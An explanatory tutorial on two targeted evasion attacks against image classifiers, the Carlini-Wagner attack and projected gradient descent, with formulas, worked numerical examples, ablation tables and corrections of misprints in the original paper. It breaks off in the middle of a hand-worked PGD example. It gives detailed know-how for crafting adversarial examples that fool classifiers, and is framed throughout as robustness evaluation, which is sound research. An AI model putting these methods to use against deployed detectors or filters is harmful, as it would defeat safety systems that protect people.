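# The Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent: how two targeted evasion attacks work, what they cost and how they compare

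## What a targeted evasion attack has to solve

The Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two algorithms for fooling a neural network that sorts inputs into classes. Each starts from an input that the network classifies correctly, usually an image, and alters it slightly until the network assigns it a class the attacker chose beforehand. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the first algorithm and used it to break a defence that had stopped earlier attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the second central to testing and training robust models. Researchers use both mainly to measure robustness. A model is more robust if it is harder to find an adversarial example close to an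 ordinary input.

The Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent are both evasion attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker changes inputs to a trained model, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training. An evasion attacker can change only the input, not the model's parameters.

### The classifier and the attacker's access

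To a classifier, a greyscale image of n pixels is a list x of n numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. The network turns this list into one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits, written Z(x). A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves order, so this is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph the logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "cat".

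Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a particular class. Here it is 0.41 for "cat" and 2.41 for "ship". During training, the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, meaning the rate at which it changes as each parameter changes, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the correct class. An attacker can use the same algorithm to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, then keep the parameters fixed and adjust the image slightly to reduce the loss on "ship".

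Doing this requires white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients through it. This assumption is generous to the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies it with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The paper adds that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against attackers who know less, while the reverse does not hold. Keeping the model secret also gives limited protection, because an outsider can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the result against the original.

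Real attackers may not use optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without any optimisation. White-box attacks are better evidence of a model's worst case than of the attacks it will face in use.

### What counts as close

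Carlini and Wagner write the attacker's problem as follows, where δ is the perturbation, t is the target class and D is some measure of distance:

minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The last condition, known as a box constraint, keeps the result a valid image, since no pixel can be darker than black or lighter than white. (A stored image also needs whole-number intensities from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner leave that out of the optimisation and round at the end.)

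For D, most of the literature uses one of three norms. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. Take an image of three pixels with intensities (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and two ways of altering it:

| Perturbation δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

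The first perturbation is smaller under L0 and L2, but the second is smaller under L∞. The norms differ much more when there are more coordinates. Inception v3, a photograph classifier that several of the early papers attacked, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. Shifting every number by one intensity level out of 255 gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of only 0.004 but an L2 size of about 2, twice that of changing one greyscale pixel from black to white. A radius therefore has no meaning without its norm, and attacks under different norms solve different problems.

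None of the three norms is a good model of human vision, as most people who use them admit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for L∞ on the grounds that a classifier should ignore differences too small for a camera or file format to record. This argument covers only very small perturbations. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend working with them, arguing that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

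### Choosing the target

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the target class t, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it outputs any wrong class. The difference may not matter much when classes are few and distinct, but ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, many of them similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, observed that an untargeted attack there can end with one breed of sled dog classified as another. They preferred to target the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for the image, so that a dog might be classified as an airplane.

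The difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on the target class t, so Carlini and Wagner report three cases. In the average case, they draw the target at random from the incorrect classes. They also attack every incorrect class and report the easiest to reach as the best case and the hardest as the worst case. On ImageNet, they save time by approximating the best and worst cases with 100 randomly sampled targets. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, one of their strongest configurations succeeded every time, with a mean L2 perturbation of 1.94 in the best case, 3.47 in the average case and 6.03 in the worst. A reader who guesses the wrong rule for choosing the target can therefore misjudge the perturbation an attack needs by a factor of three.

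The best case, in which the attacker tries every target and keeps the closest result, also works as an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner describe the ordinary untargeted attack as a substitute that needs less computation but is often less accurate. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of how the accuracy is lost. The input is a single number, the correct class is 0, and the attacker may move the input up to a fixed distance left or right. As the input moves right, class 1 gains on class 0 but never overtakes it within the permitted range. As it moves left, class 2 does overtake class 0. An untargeted attack that pushes up whichever wrong class is currently ahead will, if it starts on the right, follow class 1 to the edge of the range and fail. With two random starts, this attack has a 75% chance of success,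 while running one targeted attack for each wrong class always succeeds.

### Why the label is no use to gradient descent

Gradient descent repeatedly moves an input a short way in the direction in which some quantity falls fastest. The label can't be that quantity because it changes only in jumps. Brightening one pixel by a hundredth almost always leaves the label as "cat", though with enough brightening it flips. The label's rate of change is zero everywhere except at the flip, where it is undefined, so at the starting image there is no slope towards "ship".

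The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that tends to fall as success gets nearer. If a small perturbation changes the logits of the earlier photograph from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.9, 1 and 0.1, the predicted label stays the same, but the cross-entropy for "ship" drops from 2.41 to 2.25, which is enough to guide the search.

However, a surrogate only approximates the attacker's goal. If the probability of "ship" is above one half, or equivalently its cross-entropy is below 0.69, the label is always "ship". At lower probabilities, the label also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With three classes, "ship" is the label at 0.34 if the other two have 0.33 each, but not at 0.49 if one of the others has 0.51. The attacker therefore has to check the label separately. A loss that is easy to reduce may also be a poor guide to the nearest point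 where the label changes.

### Two ways to pose the problem

With a surrogate loss L in hand, the attacker has two quantities to keep small, the loss and the perturbation, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, divide the field by how an attack resolves this conflict. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

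minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

A fixed-budget attack sets a radius ε in advance and pushes the loss down as far as it will go inside that radius:

minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The Carlini-Wagner attack is of the minimum-norm kind and PGD of the fixed-budget kind. (Papers on untargeted attacks usually maximise the loss on the correct class, which is why PGD often appears as a maximisation.)

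The two kinds of attack also produce different outputs. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and the success rate at any radius is the fraction of those distances that fall below it. A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeded on each image at one radius. However, the input it finds may lie well inside the target class, while a minimum-norm attack typically stops just past the boundary.

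Neither optimisation is guaranteed to find the best solution, and usually an exact one can't be found. A neural network's loss is not convex, so descent can stop at a local minimum. The distance an attack finds is therefore at least as large as the true minimum, and its success rate is at most the true one. Gowal and colleagues warn that a weak attack therefore overstates a model's robust accuracy and "may give a false sense of security". Failure to find an adversarial example is evidence about the model only to the extent that the attack was a good one.

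### Earlier attacks

NIST traces early evasion attacks back to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown how to slip past the linear classifiers in spam filters. For deep networks the story starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial example". They posed the minimum-norm problem with the L2 norm and then replaced it with something an optimiser could handle:

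minimise c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses past gradients to estimate a function's curvature and keeps every coordinate within bounds. They searched over values of c for one that gave a small successful perturbation. Here c multiplies the size term, but in Carlini and Wagner's paper it multiplies the misclassification term, so raising it has the opposite effect.

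The attack worked on every sample that Szegedy and colleagues tried. On MNIST, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one simple classifier's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left accuracy at 51%. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, so an attacker needs gradients, or some substitute for them.

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues gave up precision for speed with the fast gradient sign method, which follows from treating the loss as a straight-line function near x. If g is the gradient, a perturbation δ then changes the loss by Σ gᵢδᵢ. When no coordinate may move by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving each one by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

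δ = ε · sign(g)

The loss rises by ε Σ |gᵢ|, which grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses this to explain how changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

Their method raises the loss on the correct class. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes a targeted version alongside it, which lowers the loss on t, so the sign flips: δ = −ε · sign(∇L(x, t)). A single step is crude because the straight-line approximation is good only close to x. On ImageNet, the untargeted version caused errors on 63% to 69% of images for every ε from 2 to 32 intensity levels, so making ε sixteen times larger made little difference.

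The obvious fix is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. In their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel by one intensity level per step, then clipped the result to keep each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. With ε at 16, they took 20 steps. When they targeted the least likely class, the model misclassified more than 99% of the resulting images, though that figure counts any error, not only classification as the target class. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this iterated method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), the name now commonly used for it.

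### Counting the cost

The amount of computation in an iteration varies between attacks, so iteration counts are not a reliable way to compare them. Cinà and colleagues note that some attacks make one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while others add restarts or an internal search over their own settings. They count queries instead, where one query is one pass through the model in either direction. A forward pass computes the logits and the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient. The fast gradient sign method uses two queries per image. Twenty iterated steps use forty, plus one more forward pass to check the final label. The L-BFGS attack runs a whole optimisation for every value of c it tries.

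In work on black-box attacks, "query" has a narrower meaning. The attacker submits one input to a model whose internals they cannot see, and the model returns a label or a set of scores but no gradient. Black-box query counts are therefore not comparable with white-box ones.

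## The Carlini-Wagner attack: searching for the smallest change that works

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner published three attacks, one each for the L2, L∞ and L0 norms. "The Carlini-Wagner attack" usually means the L2 attack, and the other two reuse most of its parts. Like the earlier L-BFGS attack, the L2 attack turns the condition "the label must be t" into a penalty that an ordinary optimiser can reduce. It differs mainly in the penalty it uses.

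### A penalty in place of a constraint

The L2 attack solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖δ‖₂² is the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation, and f is a loss that should be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target class t. The positive trade-off constant c sets the weight of f. It is fixed within a single run of the attack, and an outer search finds it by running the attack repeatedly.

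A toy case shows how the two terms interact. Suppose the attacker controls one number δ, and the leading class is ahead of the target by 6 − 2δ, so the label changes at δ = 3. Let the loss be this lead, cut off at zero:

δ² + c · max(6 − 2δ, 0)

The slope of this sum before the boundary is 2δ − 2c. If c is 1, the minimum is at δ = 1, short of the boundary, so the attack fails. If c is 3 or more, the minimum is at δ = 3, the smallest change that works. Without the cut-off, the minimum would be at δ = c for every c, and a c of 10 would move the input more than three times as far as necessary.

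In the toy case, any c above 3 works equally well. But in a real network, a large c makes the first steps of descent follow whatever direction reduces f fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search can end in a poor local minimum.

### The margin loss and the confidence parameter

For f, Carlini and Wagner settled on a margin loss computed from the logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

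The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than t. Subtracting the target's logit gives the highest-scoring other class's lead over the target, which is negative once the target is ahead. The confidence parameter κ, which is zero or positive, sets the lowest value the loss can take.

In this example, the attack starts from the photograph with logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", and its target is "ship". The table shows the photograph in two later states, whose logits are made up.

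| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Rival's lead over "ship" | Loss, κ = 0 | Loss, κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0.5, 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0, −0.5, 6 | −6 | 0 | −5 |

At the start, the loss is 2 for both values of κ. Reducing it means raising the logit for "ship" relative to the one for "cat". The logit for "dog" does not affect the loss unless it exceeds the one for "cat". The distance term pulls every pixel back towards its original value, and the optimiser follows the combined slope of the loss and the distance term.

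Once "ship" leads by 2, the optimiser's next step depends on κ. With κ = 0, the loss has reached its floor and has no slope, so only the distance term has an effect and the optimiser shrinks the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives this as the benefit of the margin loss over cross-entropy. The shrinking continues until "ship" falls behind and the loss becomes active again, so the image tends to stay near the boundary. With κ = 5, the optimiser keeps increasing the lead and starts shrinking the perturbation only when "ship" leads by 5. In the last row of the table, it is shrinking the perturbation under both settings.

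A lead of 5 logits makes the target about 148 times as probable as the runner-up, since e⁵ ≈ 148. With κ = 0 the two can be almost level, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another review, warns that any slight further change may then undo the misclassification. A larger κ makes the adversarial example sturdier but requires a larger perturbation. The effect of a given κ also depends on the scale of the network's logits. Doubling all the logits changes no label but doubles every lead, so the same κ becomes easier to reach.

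Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results and raised it when they wanted adversarial examples that also fool a second model. In one experiment they trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data, attacked the first and tried the results on the second. The share that fooled the second model rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at a κ of about 20. When the second model used defensive distillation, the defence they set out to break, reaching that level took a κ of 40.

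Programs often use a slightly different form of the loss. Carlini (2016) used max(0, rival − target + κ) in *l2_attack.py*, the code for the L2 attack. This is the published formula plus κ. Adding a constant leaves the gradient unchanged, so the optimiser behaves identically. Only the interpretation of the loss values changes. Zero in the code's version means that the target leads by at least κ, whereas zero or below in the published version means that the target is at least level with its rival.

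### Keeping the pixels in range

The objective doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Unlike box-constrained L-BFGS, most optimisers used with neural networks can't enforce these limits, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of enforcing them.

The simplest way to keep the pixels valid is to clip each one back into the range from 0 to 1 after every step. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, but it differs from the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues, which also projects the image back to within ε of the original. Carlini and Wagner expected clipping to cause problems for optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because it changes the image without correcting the momentum.

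Another option is to clip only the copy of the variable that goes into f. If a pixel's variable drifts up to 1.3, the network receives 1, and it still receives 1 if the variable moves to 1.2. f therefore has no slope in that coordinate for descent to follow, even if a darker pixel would help.

The published attack uses a change of variables. It gives each pixel an unrestricted number wᵢ and computes the pixel from it:

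x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The program starts from the original image by setting wᵢ = arctanh(2xᵢ − 1), the inverse of the formula. The three-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) becomes w = (−0.69, 0, 1.10). A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so Carlini's code first scales the image very slightly towards mid-grey.

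The slope of x′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ is 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.18 for one at 0.9 and about 0.02 for one at 0.99, so the same step in w changes a mid-grey pixel far more than a nearly white one. Pixels close to the limits change slowly, but their slope never drops to exactly zero, so they can't get stuck as they can with clipping inside f.

### One run from start to finish

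With these parts in place, a run at fixed c goes as follows.

1. The program takes the image x, the target t and the settings c and κ, and converts x to w.
2. It computes the image x′ from w, passes it through the network and obtains the logits.
3. From the logits and the distance between x′ and x, it computes ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′).
4. A backward pass gives the gradient of this sum with respect to w, and the optimiser updates w.
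5. If x′ meets the success condition and lies closer to x than any earlier success, the program stores it.
6. After the last iteration, the program returns the stored image, or reports a failure if there is none.

Step 5 matters because the image keeps crossing the boundary, so the last image may be a failure or may be further from the original than an earlier success. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks and defences, describes the same rule of keeping the success with the smallest perturbation.

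The optimiser in step 4 is Adam, a variant of gradient descent commonly used to train networks. It keeps a running average of each coordinate's gradient and divides it by the recent typical size of that gradient. The step size in each coordinate therefore depends mainly on a preset learning rate, which partly makes up for the small slopes near black and white. Adam's first step moves every coordinate of w by almost exactly the learning rate, which is 0.01 in the released code. If that step brightens every pixel, the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) becomes roughly (0.203, 0.505, 0.902). Before the first step, δ is zero and the distance term has no slope, so the margin loss alone sets the direction.

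Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. Both found solutions of the same quality as Adam did, but took considerably longer.

Any of them can still end in a local minimum. To reduce that risk, the attack described in the paper runs the descent from several random points near the original image, drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. An early version of the paper reported that these extra starts reduced the perturbation by 12% on average. Carlini's published code always starts at the original image, so running it unmodified gives a somewhat weaker attack than the one in the paper.

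#### Rounding to whole intensity levels

After the optimisation, Carlini and Wagner round each pixel to the nearest whole intensity level. Rounding was harmless in earlier attacks because they made larger changes, but it can make this attack fail. On ImageNet, with random targets, the mean L2 perturbation was 0.96. Spread evenly over the 268,203 numbers of an Inception v3 input, that would change each by less than half an intensity level, and rounding would erase it all. A perturbation this small can survive rounding only if it is concentrated on some of the pixels.

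When rounding weakens an adversarial example, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, and they report that this never failed. They measure all their success rates on rounded images. The released L2 code returns unrounded values, so its distances are for a slightly easier problem.

The attack succeeded on every image in the paper's main comparison. With random targets, the mean L2 perturbation was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Three years later, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) called the attack the state of the art for finding small L2 perturbations, but too slow to use during training.

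### Seven losses and three ways of keeping pixels in range

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) chose the margin loss by experiment. It tested seven candidates for f with each of the three ways of keeping pixels in range, and ran each of the 21 combinations on 1,000 random MNIST instances. The attacks used 10,000 Adam iterations for each of 20 values of c.

In the table below, P is the highest probability among the other classes minus the target's probability, and M is the same difference computed from logits. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of max(x, 0). Each cell gives the mean L2 perturbation for randomly chosen targets, followed by the success rate.

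| Loss | Change of variables | Clipping inside f | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy for t | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2: max(P, 0) | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3: softplus(P) − log 2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4: max(0.5 − F(x′)ₜ, 0) | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5: a logarithm of F(x′)ₜ | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
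| f6: max(M, 0) | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7: softplus(M) − log 2 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

f6, the margin loss with κ = 0, performs best. The means cover only successful attacks, and f2 failed on more than half of the instances, so its lower mean of 3.22 probably comes from the easier ones.

With a good loss function, projection did no worse than the change of variables. For f6, it gave 3.41 against 3.47 with random targets, and 5.89 against 6.03 with the hardest target for each image. The expected trouble with momentum did not appear. Clipping inside f was clearly worse, at 4.11. These results give no reason to think that the attack's strength depends on the tanh change of variables, its best-known feature.

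#### Why losses on probabilities do badly

The three losses that often failed, f2, f3 and f4, all use probabilities directly. Suppose a confident network gives "cat" a logit of 20, "dog" 10 and "ship" 0. The probability of "ship" is about two in a billion. Raising its logit by 1 brings the probability to nearly six in a billion, so a loss based on probabilities hardly changes, while the logit margin between "cat" and "ship" falls from 20 to 19.

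No single value of c suits such a loss, because its gradient varies too much. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* reports an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, roughly one millionth, around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The search can only start if c is very large, and for f4 the average was a million. Closer to the boundary the gradient grows, and the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance term. The target's logit, by contrast, rises almost linearly on the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so one value of c can work for the whole path.

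This explanation doesn't fit cross-entropy, although the paper extends it there. Cross-entropy for the target is the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(Z(x′)ⱼ) minus Z(x′)ₜ. Its slope with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the target. When "cat" has a probability near 1 and "ship" one near 0, the slopes are close to 1 for "cat" and −1 for "ship", the same as for the margin loss, because the logarithm cancels the flatness of softmax. The results agree with this, since cross-entropy succeeded every time. Its more likely handicap is that it has no cut-off, so it keeps falling as the target probability rises, even after the label has changed.

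Among the objectives that always succeeded, cross-entropy was the worst, with a mean perturbation about 25% larger than that of f6. The paper calls it the worst of all seven, but f2, f3 and f4 had far lower success rates.

#### Misprints in the formulas

Two of the seven formulas can't be right as printed. The first reads

f1(x′) = −loss(x′) + 1

where the loss is the cross-entropy for the target. For the photograph labelled "cat", the cross-entropy for "ship" is 2.41, so f1 is −1.41. A negative value should mean that the attack has succeeded, and minimising f1 further would make "ship" even less likely. The sign is evidently reversed, and the intended formula was probably loss(x′) − 1. With logarithms to base 2 this is zero when the target has a probability of one half.

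The other misprint is in

f5(x′) = −log(2F(x′)ₜ − 2)

A probability is at most 1, so the number inside the logarithm is never positive and the formula has no real value. Dropping the final "− 2" gives −log(2F(x′)ₜ), which also reaches zero at a probability of one half. But this repaired f5 differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so it should guide the optimiser much as f1 does, yet the experiment found 3.58 for one and 4.35 for the other. Perhaps the code for f5 had a cut-off at zero that the printed formula omits, which would explain why its results are so close to those of f6. Carlini (2024) later used the printed list to test language models, asking which of the seven equations are incorrect.

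Even when repaired, f1 and f5 meet only half of the paper's requirement, as does f4, because the target can be the most likely class with a probability below one half. These problems don't affect f6, whose formula is correct.

The distances in the table may be squared, as they are in the attack's objective. For what appears to be the same L2 attack on MNIST, the paper's main comparison gives means of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for the easiest, random and hardest targets, while the seven-loss experiment gives 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the square roots of the larger numbers are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, fairly close to the smaller ones. If the table does list squared distances, the ranking of the losses that always succeeded would probably stand, but cross-entropy's disadvantage would shrink from about 25% to about 12%.

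### The L∞ attack

Carlini and Wagner tried to attack under the L∞ norm by replacing the squared length with ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any coordinate. They got very poor results because ‖δ‖∞ has a slope only in the coordinate that is currently changed the most.

Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the margin loss pushes both upwards, and each step moves a pixel by 0.02. The penalty acts only on the largest change, so the first step lowers the first pixel's change to 0.48 while the second's rises to 0.51. The second is now the largest, so the next step lowers it to 0.49 while the first rises to 0.50, which returns the optimiser to where it started.

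The repair is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ at 0.45, the changes to both pixels exceed the threshold, so the optimiser reduces them together. The threshold starts at 1. No pixel can change by more than that, so the penalty is zero and the optimiser at first works only on misclassification. If every change ends up below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the solution it just found. It stops when it can no longer keep all the changes below the threshold.

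The paper prints the penalty without the absolute value, so a pixel darkened by 0.8 would incur no penalty. *attack_cw.py*, an implementation based on the authors' code, includes the absolute value. When the largest change is below τ, the program saves time by lowering τ to 0.9 times that change. It stops once τ reaches 1/256, about one intensity level. Because τ starts at 1 and falls by at least 10% each round, the program needs at most 53 rounds for each value of c.

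Carlini and Wagner write that on ImageNet this attack can produce any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, but their averages suggest that most targets need a larger, though still very small, change. One intensity level is about 0.004, which matches the mean change for untargeted attacks. The mean was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01, or about two and a half levels, for the least likely class.

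### The L0 attack

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change, estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to the result, and permanently resets the least important pixel to its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful result. The estimate multiplies the pixel's change δᵢ by the gradient of f at that pixel, because even a large change matters little if the pixel hardly affects the loss. Ranking pixels by the size of their change alone gave results with 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The implementation in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) saves time by freezing several pixels per round and starting each round from the previous solution. With random targets, the attack changed an average of 16 of the 784 pixels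 in an MNIST image and 410 pixels in an ImageNet photograph. The procedure stops when it cannot shrink the set of changed pixels further, but a different order of elimination might have led to a smaller set.

The elastic-net attack, a later method, gets sparser changes without elimination. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that keeps the margin loss and the squared length, and adds the sum of the absolute pixel changes, weighted by β. After each gradient step, it restores the original value of any pixel that has moved by less than β. Setting β to zero gives the Carlini-Wagner L2 objective.

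## Projected gradient descent: the strongest effect within a fixed limit

PGD searches for the valid image with the lowest target-class loss within a fixed radius ε of the original, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works. The points within ε of the original form a ball, which is round under the L2 norm. Under L∞ it is a cube with sides of length 2ε, because each coordinate may move by up to ε in either direction.

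### The update and its two signs

Each iteration takes a step along the gradient and then moves the result back to the nearest allowed image if it has left the permitted region. Under L∞, the targeted attack steps down the loss of the target class t:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ − α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, t)) )

The untargeted attack steps up the loss of the true class y:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

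Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k iterations, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. Mądry and colleagues wrote the untargeted version, which increases the loss and so is descent on the negative of the loss. Gowal and colleagues remark that they keep the acronym PGD although they use gradient ascent.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) explains that the attacker turns the untargeted attack into the targeted one by replacing y with t and reversing the sign of the step. Both changes are necessary. A program that replaces the label but keeps the plus sign drives the image away from the target class, and its near-zero success rate could be mistaken for robustness. With only two classes, the two attacks are the same, because making "cat" less probable makes "ship" more probable.

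### Projecting back into the ball

Let w be the total perturbation after a step, before any correction. The projection finds the allowed δ that minimises the squared distance Σ (wᵢ − δᵢ)².

Under L∞, each coordinate has its own limit and its own term in the sum, so the program can treat the coordinates separately. The first clip leaves wᵢ unchanged if it lies between −ε and ε, and otherwise moves it to the nearer end of that range. A second clip brings the pixel xᵢ + δᵢ into the range from 0 to 1. Together, the clips restrict δᵢ to the range from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that applying them in either order gives the exact projection.

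Under L2, a perturbation longer than ε shrinks to length ε and keeps its direction:

δ = ε · w / ‖w‖₂

By the triangle inequality, every point in the ball is at least ‖w‖₂ − ε from w, and the rescaled point is exactly that far away. Adding the pixel limits makes the projection harder, because clipping and rescaling interfere with each other. For example, if two pixels have values (0.9, 0.5), the radius is 0.5 and the proposed perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), the first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it is white.

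| Method | Resulting perturbation | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.100, 0.400) | 0.41 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.098, 0.490) | 0.50 |
| Exact projection | (0.100, 0.490) | 0.50 |

All three results are allowed, but rescaling first leaves almost a fifth of the radius unused. Liang and colleagues also found that clipping first was the much better approximation in practice. The pixel limits matter most under the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. *Mind the box* (2021) attributes this to the usual radii, which are 12 for L1 but only 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

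Teaching versions of PGD sometimes leave out one of the two L∞ clips, which gives the attacker more freedom than the problem allows. In *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack* (Chan, 2020), the limit applies to the distance from the previous image, not from the original, so ten steps can move a pixel ten times as far as one step. The code in the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* keeps the perturbation within ε but doesn't clip the pixel values, so a black pixel can fall below the valid range.

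### The direction of the step

The sign step comes from the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to one PGD step with α = ε, taken from the original image. If the limit on the step is an L2 length instead, the same straight-line approximation gives a step along the gradient itself, scaled to length α:

targeted L2 step = −α · ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, t) / ‖∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, t)‖₂

Both rules discard the overall size of the gradient, which can vary greatly. In an untargeted attack on a network with logits of 20 for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", the loss on "cat" initially changes by only about 0.00005 per unit of its logit, so a step proportional to the gradient would barely change the image. A normalised step changes the image by a known amount, and Mądry and colleagues chose the sign step because it made the step size simpler to set.

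The sign step also discards the relative sizes of the gradient's coordinates, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it greatly. This does no harm under L∞, because moving one pixel to its limit doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under L2, the limit applies to all the pixels' changes combined, so the step should make the largest changes where the gradient is largest.

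### Two iterations by hand

This example applies a targeted L∞ attack with ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1 to the same three-pixel image, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The run starts from the original image, and the gradients are invented.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Gradient of the target's loss | 0.80 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| After the first step | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
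| New gradient | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
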